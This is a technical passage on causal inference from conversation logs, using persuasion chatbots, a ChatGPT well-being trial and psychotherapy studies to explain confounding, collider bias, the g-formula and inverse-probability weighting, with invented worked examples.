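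If the researcher knows whether the people who left donated, the solution is to keep everyone in the analysis. In the first example, including them brings both donation rates back to 50%. If their outcomes are missing, the researcher can still calculate the range of possible effects. The lowest estimate assumes that none of the 400 people who left after guilt donated and all of the 200 who left after the neutral fact did, and the highest assumes the reverse. The effect of the guilt opening could be anywhere from −27 to +33 percentage points. That range is too wide to be of much use, which is a good reason to collect the outcome in a way that does not depend on finishing the conversation.

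Restricting the data to long conversations is less of a problem when a researcher is studying a later message. A message sent at the fifth turn cannot have affected who reached the fifth turn, so the researcher can study its effect among the people who did. The result applies only to them, and the earlier replies may still be confounders. The researcher must not use the same restricted data to estimate the effect of the opening.

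Conversation length also affects some measures of strategy. If a researcher measures the share of a persuader's messages that appeal to guilt, one appeal makes up half of the messages when the persuader sends two and a tenth when the persuader sends ten. When a target leaves soon after an appeal to guilt, the share is therefore high partly because the target left.

### Time spent in a four-week chatbot trial

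In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a four-week randomised trial on loneliness and emotional dependence rather than persuasion. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Time spent talking raised the same problem here, because the researchers asked participants to talk for at least five minutes a day but did not assign any extra time, and participants could continue for as long as they liked. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the assigned tasks and voices among the trial's limitations because they may have led to unnatural use.

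Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. Long sessions may have caused some of this, or people who were struggling may have talked for longer. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, which helps account for existing problems but not for an event during the month, such as the end of a relationship, that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the design cannot establish whether duration caused these outcomes. To establish that, the researchers would have needed to assign different amounts of daily use. *Investigating Affective Use* also notes that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show the effect of using one compared with not using one.

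Time spent also affects how to interpret the results for voice, which the researchers did assign at random. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot about 1.9 minutes a day longer than people who typed, and average use across the trial was only about five minutes a day. Duration was therefore partly a result of the treatment, but the main regressions held it fixed. In those regressions, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, on a five-point scale, and each additional standard deviation of daily use was associated with 0.11 points more dependence.

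The comparison that randomisation supports leaves duration out. In a linear regression, we can work out roughly what it would have been:

$$\text{difference without adjustment} \approx -0.114 + 0.106 \times \frac{1.87}{\text{SD of daily minutes}}$$

If the standard deviation were three minutes, the difference would shrink from −0.114 to about −0.05. More than half of the engaging voice's apparent advantage would then come from comparing it with text at equal durations, even though the voice itself made people talk for longer. This holds whether or not long sessions cause dependence. The advantage was also uncertain. In another analysis, which used weekly measurements and accounted for repeated answers from the same people, it was 0.05 points and statistically insignificant even with duration held fixed.

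Comparing voice and text users who talk for the same length of time may not isolate the effect of the voice, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For instance, someone who stops after five minutes despite an engaging voice inviting them to keep chatting may have more friends to talk to than someone who stops after five minutes of typing. Adjusting for length of use therefore raises the same problem as adjusting for a cold reply.

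### Which measurements are safe to adjust for

In an experiment that randomly assigns the opening or the whole policy, researchers can safely adjust for anything they measured before assignment, such as age, past donations, personality questionnaire answers, and the target's initial score on the outcome. Random assignment already makes the groups comparable on average, so adjusting mainly makes the estimate more precise. The gain in precision can be large when the initial score predicts the final one well. In the four-week trial, a regression with initial loneliness and a few other covariates accounted for about 75% of the variation in later loneliness.

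When the treatment is a later message, the replies before it also become candidates for adjustment:

| Measurement | Effect of the opening | Effect of the second message |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire before the conversation | Safe to include | Safe to include, but seldom enough |
| First reply | Leave out | Include if the persuader may have reacted to it |
| Second reply | Leave out | Leave out |
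| Average of all replies | Leave out | Leave out |
| Total length of the conversation | Leave out | Leave out |

The table applies when the opening is chosen at random, the persuader sees the first reply before choosing the second message, and the analyst wants the total effect of each message, including any part that works through later replies.

When a researcher asks a question can matter as much as what the question is about. A target's age does not change during a conversation, so asking for it afterwards does little harm. But someone who has just refused to donate may answer "How generous are you?" differently than they would have beforehand. Even an early reply can be scored with bias if the coder has read the whole transcript, because knowing how the conversation ended may affect the score. The coder should see only the text up to and including that reply.

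One regression in the four-week trial shows how easily these kinds of measurement get mixed, because it includes age, gender and initial loneliness alongside satisfaction with the chatbot and conversation quality. Participants could judge their satisfaction only after using the chatbot, and the voice they received may have changed it. The coefficients for voice therefore leave out any effect that works through satisfaction, and may contain collider bias. OpenAI also reports that people who saw the AI as a friend tended to have worse outcomes. If some of them came to see it that way during the month, this view may be a result of the conversations and not a trait that explains them.

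Without randomisation, adjusting even for a measurement taken before the conversation can occasionally introduce bias. Suppose a charity runs adverts in some weeks and uses a guilt-based chatbot in the same weeks. Whether a visitor arrived through an advert depends on the campaign and perhaps on the visitor's generosity, which would make it a collider. If advertising has no other connection with donating, adjusting for how visitors arrived can create a correlation between use of the guilt-based chatbot and generosity. Such cases are probably less common than ordinary confounding, and leaving out an important prior trait is usually the greater danger, but the analyst should have a reason for including each covariate.

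Safe covariates may also not be enough. Suppose a questionnaire in the invented study correctly identifies receptive and unreceptive people 80% of the time. Adjusting only for its answers reduces the false harm of guilt in the second message from 20 points to about 13. Some error remains because each group of people with similar answers still includes both receptive and unreceptive people, and the chatbot still sends more guilt to those who replied coldly. Adjusting for the first reply removes the whole error, even though the reply predicts receptiveness no better than the questionnaire, because the chatbot used the reply to choose its message.

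## What the order of messages can and cannot show

A log records which message came first. If a target replies coldly after a persuader appeals to guilt, the reply cannot have affected that appeal, because the persuader had already sent it. But this is not enough to infer that appeals to guilt make people cold, even if cold replies tend to follow them.

The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The persuader had already read the target's earlier replies, so the target's disposition may have led to both the appeal and the cold reply after it. If so, the reply would have been just as cold without the appeal. The conclusion requires the further premise that nothing that influenced the persuader's choice of message also affected the reply by another route, and the order of the messages cannot establish that.

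A later reply cannot have caused an earlier message, so a refusal in turn six did not prompt an appeal to guilt in turn five, though the reluctance behind the refusal could have. A target may decide against giving in turn two but say so only in turn six, and the persuader may notice hints in between. This is one reason appeals to guilt might come late in a conversation. Similarly, a target may enter a donation after the conversation but have settled on it much earlier, so that decision could have influenced the persuader's messages. Order can also be hard to interpret when both people type at once, because a reply that arrives after one message may answer the message before it.

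### Predicting the next reply

The simplest method that uses order is the turn-pair average. The researcher scores the reply immediately after each message that uses a given strategy, then averages the scores. Petrova and colleagues used this method to compare replies to messages that used guilt with replies in general. Their comparison measures an effect of guilt only if the people who received those messages would otherwise have replied like everyone else.

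In lag-sequential analysis, coders categorise every message and reply, and the researcher calculates how often each type of reply follows each type of message, either immediately (lag 1) or a set number of turns later. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* used this method on 66 counselling sessions with people who had schizophrenia. After a question about not taking medication, 58% of patients' statements favoured not taking it, compared with 6% after therapist statements that fitted none of the main categories. The paper describes patients' statements as "elicited" by the therapist's. Some surely were, since asking about skipped medication prompts patients to talk about it. But therapists are also more likely to ask that question of patients who have been skipping their medication.

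Pooling the sessions can by itself create an association between what therapists ask and what patients say. Suppose some patients often talk about stopping their medication, and their therapists ask about it more than other therapists do. In the pooled table, asking about it will be associated with talking about it, even if each patient would have said the same things within a session whatever the therapist asked.

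Granger causality, an idea from economics, sets a stricter test. The persuader's past messages must improve the prediction of the next reply beyond what the target's own past replies already allow. This deals with part of the problem, because a cold person's earlier replies were probably cold too. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, built a version of the test for text, which they call semantic transfer entropy. For a conversation between two people, it is

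$$\mathrm{STE} = \mathrm{E}\big[\log_2 p(R \mid R^-, M^-) - \log_2 p(R \mid R^-)\big]$$

R is the target's next reply, R⁻ is the target's earlier replies, and M⁻ is the persuader's earlier messages. A language model estimates both probabilities, but the persuader's messages are masked for the second.

In 300 of the PersuasionForGood conversations, the persuader's messages improved the prediction of the target's words by an average of 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word), while the target's messages improved the prediction of the persuader's words by only 0.05 bits. Persuaders could still be choosing their strategies in response to targets, which would weaken the argument from timing. Over a message of 20 tokens, 0.05 bits per token adds up to 1 bit, which is enough to determine which of two equally likely strategies the persuader uses. Most of the wording of a message depends on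 the charity and the persuader's habits, so even someone who always turned to guilt after a cold reply could score low on this measure.

Goodall and colleagues state that a causal reading is justified only if the statistical patterns stay the same throughout the conversation, no unrecorded factor drives both people's language, and the language model captures the relevant dependencies. Where these conditions are uncertain, they recommend interpreting the result only as "directed predictive coupling". The first condition looks doubtful for their data, because the transfer from persuader to target fell between the opening and the middle of the conversations.

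An invented example shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose 500 people reply coldly to a charity chatbot's opening message, and 100 of them are receptive. The chatbot can look up past donations, which do not appear in the log. It sends an appeal to guilt to 20% of the receptive people and 70% of the unreceptive people, and a fact to everyone else. Neither message affects the next reply, which is warm for 80% of the receptive people and 20% of the unreceptive people.

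Of the 300 people who get a message that uses guilt, 72 (24%) reply warmly, compared with 88 (44%) of the 200 who get a fact. All 500 gave the same kind of reply beforehand, so their earlier replies cannot account for the difference. Guilt therefore helps predict the next reply and passes the Granger test, even though it does not affect that reply.

Comparing each person's replies before and after the message would mislead in the opposite direction, by making guilt look effective. Nobody in the guilt group replied warmly before the appeal and 24% did afterwards, but those people would have replied warmly after any message. This is regression to the mean, and it is a risk whenever a persuader reacts to an unusually cold reply.

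In a typed chat between strangers, the persuader has no donor records to consult, and the log contains everything the target wrote. But a researcher who reduces the text to scores can still lose a cause of the persuader's next message. "Not today" and "I never give to charities" might both get a sentiment score of −1, but many persuaders would answer them differently. A Granger test on replies also does not establish whether the message affected the donation.

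### Inferring the arrows with an algorithm

Causal-discovery algorithms try to infer from the data alone which variables affect which. A single correlation between two variables cannot show which one affects the other, but the pattern of relationships among three or more can rule out some causal explanations. For example, if two variables are unrelated until the analyst holds a third fixed, the third may be a collider.

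GRaSP, short for Greedy Relaxations of the Sparsest Permutation, is one such algorithm. It puts the variables in some order and draws an arrow to each one from any earlier variable that still helps to predict it when the other earlier variables are held fixed. It then rearranges them to find a diagram with fewer arrows. The order of the variables, such as "logical appeal" before "donation amount", need not match the order in which people sent their messages. Several diagrams may fit the data equally well, in which case the algorithm cannot determine the direction of every arrow.

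In *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies*, Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2025) ran GRaSP on PersuasionForGood. They trained a small language model on the 300 labelled conversations and used it to label the rest. They then gave GRaSP the model's probabilities for 27 persuader strategies and 23 target strategies, along with the amount donated. The resulting diagram had arrows from target strategies to persuader strategies, including several that pointed to the persuader's logical appeals from the target's questions and positive answers.

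GRaSP assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones, but a target's receptiveness is hidden and probably affects many of them. Its inputs also include the probabilities of the 27 persuader strategies, which must add up to one. A higher probability for one strategy therefore lowers others, which produces correlations that have nothing to do with how people persuade each other.

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the arrows by counting conversations that contain both strategies. Logical appeals and positive answers to the persuader's questions, for example, appear together in 238 conversations, but this count would be the same whichever came first. They also report that targets' closing remarks prompt persuaders to appeal to the charity's credibility, and that the two appear together in 265 conversations. But people usually say goodbye at the end, so in many of these conversations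 the credibility appeal probably came first. If it did, the goodbye cannot have caused it, so the order of messages can rule out an arrow that an algorithm has drawn.

Even if an arrow from a target's reply to a persuader's strategy is correct, it shows only how persuaders react, not which reactions raise more money. Zeng and colleagues take up that second question at a later stage, where they generate alternative conversations and train a system to choose the persuader's messages. People in the original conversations gave $477.62, while predicted donations were $508.78 with causal discovery and $496.15 without it. No real person talked to the system. The predictions came from a model trained on the original conversations and their donations, so it could predict higher donations for a strategy just because persuaders had mostly used it on generous people. The results therefore do not establish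 that the system would raise more money. At most, the diagram suggests that persuaders adapt to targets, which is why the argument from timing fails.

### Chatbots and therapists who adapt

Language models also adapt to the person they are talking to, at least in style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) gave sixteen models the opening turns of existing dialogues from three sources, including film scripts and radio interviews, and had each model continue as one of the speakers. They measured how closely the model's turns resembled the other speaker's previous turn, and compared this with turns picked at random from the same source.

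The models' replies matched the length of the previous turn significantly better than random turns did in 81% of the comparisons, and shared more names with that turn in all of them. In 62.5% of comparisons, they matched its length more closely than the original human speaker's reply did. Models trained to follow instructions, as most chatbots are, generally adapted less but repeated more names. The models had no information about the speakers beyond the text, so the resemblance must have come from the text.

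A chatbot's adapting its style to the user is enough to mislead a researcher. If curt people seldom donate, and a chatbot writes shorter messages to curt people, short messages will be associated with refusals even if their length has no effect. Blevins and colleagues did not test whether a model also switches from presenting facts to appealing to guilt when a reply is cold.

Psychotherapy researchers described the general problem decades ago. In *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor*, Stiles and Shapiro (1994) criticised the habit of treating a therapist's techniques like doses of a drug. Under the drug metaphor, clients who receive more of an effective technique should improve more.

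This does not hold when therapists are responsive, meaning that they adapt to the client. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) gives the example of interpretations, in which a therapist suggests what may lie behind a client's feelings or behaviour. Clients with little capacity for insight may need interpretations more often and may also improve less. More interpretations would then be correlated with worse outcomes even if interpretations help. If therapists judged every client's needs perfectly, there might be no correlation, because clients who received many interpretations would do no better than those who needed only a few.

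In the reply *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations*, Stiles (1994) wrote that two critics, Silberschatz and Sechrest, considered the problem technical and not fundamental. Silberschatz suggested that more complex measures would solve it. Such measures could help if they captured what the therapist was reacting to, but a more precise count of interpretations would not help, because it would not show why some clients received more of them.

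One approach Kramer and Stiles review is to rate whether the therapist did the right thing at the right time. Measures of the relationship between therapist and client partly do this, and Kramer and Stiles suggest this may be why such measures predict outcomes better than counts of techniques do. However, a therapist may look more skilful when the client is visibly improving, so the rating may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain.

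Kramer and Stiles also argue that responsiveness seriously impairs randomised trials, because no two clients receive the same treatment. This seems too strong. A trial can still compare two therapies as therapists deliver them, including their adjustments, although it cannot show which technique made the difference.

### From therapist to client to drinking

Researchers who study motivational interviewing have tried to get further by following the steps between technique and outcome. In this style of counselling, the therapist encourages clients to voice their own reasons for changing. Statements in favour of change are called change talk, and statements in favour of carrying on as before are called sustain talk. The proposed chain is

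therapist's technique → change talk → less drinking

Moyers, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *From in-session behaviors to drinking outcomes*, analysed 118 recorded therapy sessions and found that certain therapist behaviours predicted change talk, both across whole sessions and from one statement to the next. Change talk also predicted drinking. Their mediation analysis gave what they called preliminary support for a chain from therapist behaviour through change talk to drinking. According to *Project PREMIR*, a summary from CASAA, the research centre that ran the project, change talk explained only a small part of the variation in drinking.

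The first step of the chain has experimental support. In *Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010), nine trainee clinicians talked to 47 students who were concerned about their drinking. The clinicians alternated between trying to evoke change talk and discussing the circumstances of the drinking without encouraging change talk. The share of the students' statements that favoured change was 1.19 standard deviations higher when the clinicians were trying to evoke change talk. Because the design determined when the clinicians used each approach, the difference is unlikely to come from clinicians reacting to motivated students. The result shows that clinicians can influence what students say, but the students may have given reasons to change simply because someone asked for them.

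The evidence that change talk reduces drinking is weaker. People who already intend to drink less will probably say so, and will also tend to drink less. An earlier paper, *Client language as a mediator of motivational interviewing efficacy*, found that change talk predicted outcomes after accounting for how severe clients' problems were at the start. But accounting for severity does not fully account for motivation, and someone with a severe problem may be especially determined to solve it.

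Magill, Apodaca and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process*, combined 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or other drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. The more therapists used the recommended skills, the more change talk they heard (a correlation of 0.55), but they also heard more sustain talk (0.40). Magill and colleagues see the second correlation as a sign that therapists explore both sides of a client's ambivalence. Session length could also contribute to both correlations, because the measures were counts of each behavior, and longer sessions leave time for more of each.

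Using proportions reduces that problem, and the correlations were much smaller. The share of a therapist's techniques that followed the recommended style correlated at 0.11 with the share of change talk, which correlated at −0.16 with later risky behaviour. If both correlations were entirely causal, a therapist one standard deviation higher on the recommended style would reduce risky behaviour through this chain by roughly 0.02 standard deviations, the product of the two correlations.

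The amount of change talk by itself did not predict outcomes, while more sustain talk went with worse outcomes (0.19). That link would appear if sustain talk kept people drinking, but also if people who intended to keep drinking said so. Magill and colleagues warn that a meta-analysis does not provide cause-and-effect data about individuals.

The two steps may also involve different kinds of change talk. *How does brief motivational intervention work?* (Gaume, Bertholet and colleagues, 2012) examined counselling for young men who drank. Some of the counsellors' skills predicted change talk, but change talk overall did not predict drinking six months later. One kind of change talk, statements about being able, wanting or needing to change, did predict later drinking, but none of the counselling skills tested predicted those statements.

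Later authors have nevertheless treated the chain as more certain than this. Goodall and colleagues write that earlier studies established a causal chain from the therapist's style to the outcome. *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* (2026) calls the link between change talk and lower substance use a "causal relationship" and suggests that evoking change talk probably reduces use, but the studies it cites for the link found an association.

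## Adjusting conversation logs turn by turn

An ordinary regression on a whole conversation must hold a reply fixed either for every message or for none. In a 1986 paper on mortality among people with long-lasting exposures, the epidemiologist James Robins proposed a method that avoids this. Analysts using it hold the reply fixed when they compare second messages but let it vary when they compare opening messages.

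### Two ways to handle two messages

Robins's method, the g-formula, estimates the average outcome if every target received the same sequence of messages. For an opening and a second message, the formula is

$$\mathrm{E}[Y(a_0,a_1)]=\sum_r P(R=r\mid A_0=a_0)\;\mathrm{E}[Y\mid A_0=a_0,\,R=r,\,A_1=a_1]$$

A₀ is the opening, R is the first reply and A₁ is the second message. The lower-case letters stand for particular values, such as a guilt opening or a cold reply. Y(a₀, a₁) is the outcome a target would have after opening a₀ and second message a₁. P(R = r | A₀ = a₀) is the share of people who give reply r after that opening, and the last term is the average outcome in the log among people with that opening, reply and second message. The sum covers every possible reply.

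In the invented fundraising data, where no message affects donations, half of the people who get the neutral opening reply warmly. Whichever message comes second, 68% of these warm repliers and 32% of the cold repliers donate, so the g-formula gives 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 32% = 50%. After the guilt opening, only a quarter reply warmly. Of these, 68% donate, as do 44% of the cold repliers, so the g-formula again gives 0.25 × 68% + 0.75 × 44% = 50%.

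| Opening, then second message | People | Donation rate in the log | g-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, then fact | 650 | 56.9% | 50% |
| Fact, then guilt | 350 | 37.1% | 50% |
| Guilt, then fact | 525 | 54.3% | 50% |
| Guilt, then guilt | 475 | 45.3% | 50% |

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by a different route. *Chapter 24 Time-varying confounding*, from an Oxford statistics course, gives the version for two treatments, which in the notation used here is

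$$\mathrm{E}[Y(a_0,a_1)]=\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_0=a_0,\,A_1=a_1\}\;Y}{P(A_0=a_0)\;P(A_1=a_1\mid A_0=a_0,\,R)}\right]$$

The term **1**{...} is 1 for people who received the sequence and 0 for everyone else. The denominator is the probability of receiving that sequence, given the person's reply. Dividing by this probability gives more weight to people who received an unlikely sequence, so that they also represent similar people who received a different one.

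Of the 250 people who replied warmly to the guilt opening, only 25 got a second guilt message. The chance of a guilt opening was 0.5 and the chance of a second guilt message after a warm reply was 0.1, so each of these 25 people has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. The 450 people who replied coldly and got a second guilt message each have a weight of about 3.3. After weighting, the warm group counts as 500 people with 340 donors, and the cold group as 1,500 people with 660 donors. The weighted donation rate is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%.

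Textbook examples from medicine follow the same pattern. *Causal Inference* includes a hypothetical HIV trial with 32,000 patients in which treatment has no effect on a health score. Comparing patients treated twice with patients never treated gives a false effect of −13.3. Holding an intermediate blood test fixed gives −8, and the g-formula gives 0. *An Introduction to G Methods* (Naimi, Cole and Kennedy, 2017) uses a similar invented study in which treatment raises a count of immune cells by 50. The unadjusted estimate is 60.9 and the adjusted one is 42.6, while the g-formula and weighting both give 50.

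The g-formula requires estimates of how targets reply to each message and how outcomes depend on the whole exchange, whereas weighting requires only the probabilities with which the persuader chose its messages. In a long conversation, either method requires statistical models, and a wrong model will make the estimate wrong. Weighting is attractive for studying an AI persuader because software chose the messages, so the probabilities may be recoverable.

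The analyst can also apply the g-formula by simulation, fixing the persuader's messages, drawing each reply from a model of how people respond, and predicting the outcome at the end. Zeng and colleagues came close to this with their alternative donation conversations, but they estimated their model of donations from confounded conversations.

### The conditions, tested on conversations

Both methods need sequential ignorability, positivity and consistency. Sequential ignorability means that, among conversations with the same recorded history, the persuader's next message is as good as random with respect to the outcome. For messages, Fresh and Shin write this as

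$$A_t \perp Y(H_t,a_t)\mid H_t$$

Here H_t is the history before message t, A_t is the message the persuader sends, and Y(H_t, a_t) is the outcome if message a_t follows that history. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

The history has to include the persuader's own earlier messages. Suppose the invented chatbot is less likely to use guilt a second time, so that after a cold reply it uses guilt on 80% of people who had the neutral opening and 40% of those who had the guilt opening. If the analyst adjusts for the cold reply but ignores the opening, 37.1% donate after guilt in the second message and 41.8% after a fact. Guilt falsely appears to reduce donations by almost 5 points because people who reply coldly are more often receptive if they had the guilt opening, and the chatbot now uses guilt less often on that group. Adjusting for the opening as well removes the error.

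That matters for studies that use strategy labels, because the label on an earlier message may be wrong. *Causal Inference* warns that random errors in recording past treatment can create an apparent effect where none exists. If a coder in this example labels each opening correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else, adjusting for the labels reduces the false harm from 4.7 points to 3.3. The language models that labelled the donation corpus agreed with one another far less than 80% of the time, so adjusting for earlier strategies in that corpus would probably leave a lot of confounding.

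Positivity means that every message being compared had some chance of following every history being considered. It barely holds in the invented data, because the chatbot seldom uses guilt after a warm reply. Each of the 25 people with a weight of 20 moves the estimated donation rate by one percentage point. If the chatbot never used guilt after warm replies, the log would contain no cases from which to estimate what happens when it does. The analyst could still study guilt after cold replies, or a policy that uses guilt only then.

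Consistency means that the outcome observed after a message is the outcome the analyst has in mind for that type of message. Broad labels make this hard to satisfy. "Guilt" might cover both a gentle reminder that children are hungry and an accusation that the target is letting them starve. If persuaders save the accusation for stubborn people, the estimate for guilt after a cold reply describes a harsher message than the estimate after a warm one.

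The same wording can convey different messages at different points in a conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" to two people. After a respectful exchange this sounds sincere, but after a series of dismissive answers it may sound sarcastic. Analysts can keep the two cases apart by comparing conversations with similar histories, but if they merge the cases, they estimate an average that may describe neither.

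Consistency also fails if the persuader changes between conversations, because the log then contains several policies under the same name. Fresh and Shin give the example of an AI that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later participants.

### A cue that the log leaves out

Researchers can check positivity by counting, at least when histories are simple, but they cannot check sequential ignorability this way because it concerns what is missing from the log. In the invented example, the persuader might see how long targets hesitate while typing, and unreceptive people might hesitate more, but the log would contain only the text.

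After the neutral opening, 500 people reply coldly, of whom 100 are receptive and 400 are not. Using the extra cue, the persuader sends a guilt message to 40% of the receptive people and 65% of the unreceptive ones. Of these 40 + 260 = 300 people, 32 + 52 = 84 donate (28%). The other 200 get a fact, and 48 + 28 = 76 of them donate (38%).

Guilt now seems to lower donations by 10 points, even though its true effect is still zero and everyone compared had the same opening and gave the same reply. With this input, the g-formula gives a 48% donation rate for a fact followed by guilt and 53% for two facts. Weighting by the probabilities in the log gives the same wrong answer, because all we can learn from the log is that 60% of cold repliers got guilt.

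The log showed the same 60% when the persuader reacted only to the reply. The only visible change is in the donation rates, which could have changed because guilt really did put people off.

### What changes when the persuader is a language model

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from its input alone, and the software then draws tokens at random to build the message. The target's characteristics can therefore affect the message only through the text and settings the system received, whereas a human persuader may also react to things that nobody could write down. If a log contains all of that text and those settings, sequential ignorability holds by construction.

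The visible conversation is only part of that input. The log should also include the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions), any notes the system kept from earlier chats, and any documents or records it retrieved. If a chatbot looks up past donations and the log omits what it found, researchers cannot see what the chatbot was reacting to. The model version and sampling settings matter too. If a charity switches to a pushier model in December, when people may be more generous anyway, the season confounds the estimated effect of the pushier messages.

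The analyst then has to use everything in the log that the model could have reacted to. Suppose the persuader in the last example was a chatbot and the cue was in the wording of the cold replies. An analyst who reduced each reply to "warm" or "cold" would get the same false 10-point harm, even with a complete log.

Knowing the probability of each message would fix this without having to find the cue. Say the log records that the chatbot had a 40% chance of using guilt with some of the cold repliers and a 65% chance with the rest. Dividing the number of people who got guilt in each group by that group's probability makes the 40 receptive people count as 100 and the 260 unreceptive people count as 400. The weighted donation rate is (80 + 80)/500 = 32%. The same calculation for those who got a fact also gives 32%, so guilt no longer appears harmful.

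Analysts seldom have these probabilities, which is a common obstacle in off-policy evaluation, where researchers estimate how one policy would perform from data collected under another. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that response probabilities are often unavailable because people use models through interfaces that do not reveal them. According to *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), the policy that produced a log is often unknown.

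Full access to the model gives the probability of any particular sentence, but the probability that a chatbot will use a strategy, such as appealing to guilt, is the sum over the countless ways it could word that appeal. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem for software agents, where many different outputs lead to one action, and calls listing them all intractable. The paper's baseline methods instead use the probability of one standard wording, which is only a proxy.

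If the operator has kept the old model, one workaround is to run it on the logged input a few hundred times, label the replies and count how often each strategy appears. This works reasonably well for common strategies, but a strategy with a true probability of 1% has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 replies, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that it was impossible.

Rerunning the model doesn't help if the operator has set it to always choose its most probable wording. The same input then always produces the same message, so every alternative message has no chance of being sent, which violates positivity.

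The remaining option is to estimate the probabilities from the log, as *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did. The researchers used 23 sessions with a health-coaching chatbot to train classifiers that predicted which tool and which style the chatbot would choose at each turn. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. A 16-point error matters a lot when the true probability is small, since treating 20% as 4% makes a weight five times too large. The paper evaluates one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run value.

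Public chat datasets lack much of what a complete log would contain. WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, includes the text, the time, the model and the user's approximate location. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models, includes the text, the model's name, and labels for language and harmful content. Neither records how likely each message was, or what the users believed or did afterwards. The donation corpus records an outcome, but its persuaders were human, so nobody can rerun their policies.

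### Histories that occur only once

Fresh and Shin point out that positivity can hold in principle but be of little use, because almost every history in a dataset of free conversation is unique. Coding the text reduces this problem less than one might expect. With ten persuader strategies and three sentiment scores for replies, there are 30 possible exchanges and 24.3 million possible histories of five exchanges, compared with 1,017 conversations in the donation corpus.

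Unique histories are less of an obstacle if the analyst knows the probability of each message. Weighting requires only that each person could have received either message, so no two people need to have the same history. This is enough to estimate the average effect of a single message, but not its effect after one particular history.

Weighting does not work well for whole sequences, because the probabilities multiply. If a chatbot uses guilt with a probability of 30% at each of ten turns, only about one conversation in 170,000 would contain guilt at every turn, so no realistic log would have enough of these conversations to estimate the effect of constant guilt. A smaller change of policy is easier to study. To estimate what would happen if the chatbot used guilt 40% of the time, the analyst would weight each guilt message by 4/3 and each other message by 6/7, and no ten-turn conversation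 would have a weight above 18.

Without the probabilities, the analyst has to group similar histories. Fresh and Shin suggest replacing the full history with a summary such as its civility, its topic or an embedding (a list of numbers a model computes from the text). The analyst then compares messages within, say, low-, medium- and high-civility conversations.

This changes the question, as Fresh and Shin acknowledge, because the estimate now concerns a type of conversation rather than one exact history. The average across types also depends on how common each type is in the data. Suppose that guilt lowers donations by 20 points in friendly conversations and has no effect in hostile ones. The average effect is −16 points if 80% of the conversations in a dataset are friendly, and −4 points if 20% are. Two studies could therefore report different average effects even if they found the same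 effect within each type of conversation.

Grouping also makes ignorability less plausible. If the summary drops a detail that the persuader reacted to and that also predicts the outcome, that detail becomes a hidden confounder. Narrower groups retain more of these details but contain fewer people who received each message, so reducing one problem makes the other worse.

The summary used for adjustment should predict both what the persuader does next and how the conversation ends. Analysts who choose it only for how well it predicts donations may omit a variable that predicts donations weakly but strongly influenced the persuader. But if the summary predicts the next message almost perfectly, there are hardly any comparable conversations in which the persuader did something else. Analysts should report this failure of positivity instead of relying on a regression to extrapolate.

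### When users choose the model

Confounding can come from how a persuader chooses messages, but also from users, who often choose the persuader. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study this second source in the evaluation of language models. They describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates its summaries highly. A difference in average ratings between models would then partly reflect differences between their readers.

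Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log with a small experiment that assigns models at random and a simulator that reruns any model on a stored input. Their main result is

$$q(x,a)=\mathrm{E}_{M\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^{*}(x,M)\big]$$

The quantity q(x, a) is the average outcome if everyone with input x used model a. M is the text the model writes, p_sim is the distribution of texts the simulator produces for that input and model, and r\*(x, M) is the average outcome in the experiment for that text and input. So the simulator establishes what each model would write, and the experiment establishes how people would rate it.

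The log does not appear in the formula. Even if two users had the same input and read the same text, the one who chose the model may have liked the text more for the same reason they chose the model. A larger log would not remove that difference. But the log can reduce random error, because it gives a rough pattern of which texts people like, and the experiment can then correct that pattern.

In one test on news summaries, Jin and Syrgkanis measured the average loss in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, from recommending a model that was not the best for an article. With 20 randomised ratings, the experiment alone had a loss of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used a log of 2,000 ratings. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

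The log without any experiment also scored 0.0128, so confounding did not ruin the recommendations, but someone who had only the log could not have known that. The test is also fairly artificial, since Jin and Syrgkanis took 48 articles with stored summaries from 20 systems and used a formula to decide which system each user would choose. How much the log helps with real users depends on how strongly their tastes affect their choices.

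For persuasion, the larger limitation is that the result covers only single, stateless responses. The simulator is valid if the stored input includes everything that affects the model's output, which is the same requirement as for a complete log. But in a conversation, later input includes the target's replies, which depend on traits that nobody recorded. Even if a simulator can generate the chatbot's next message from a stored history, it cannot generate the reply that person would have given.

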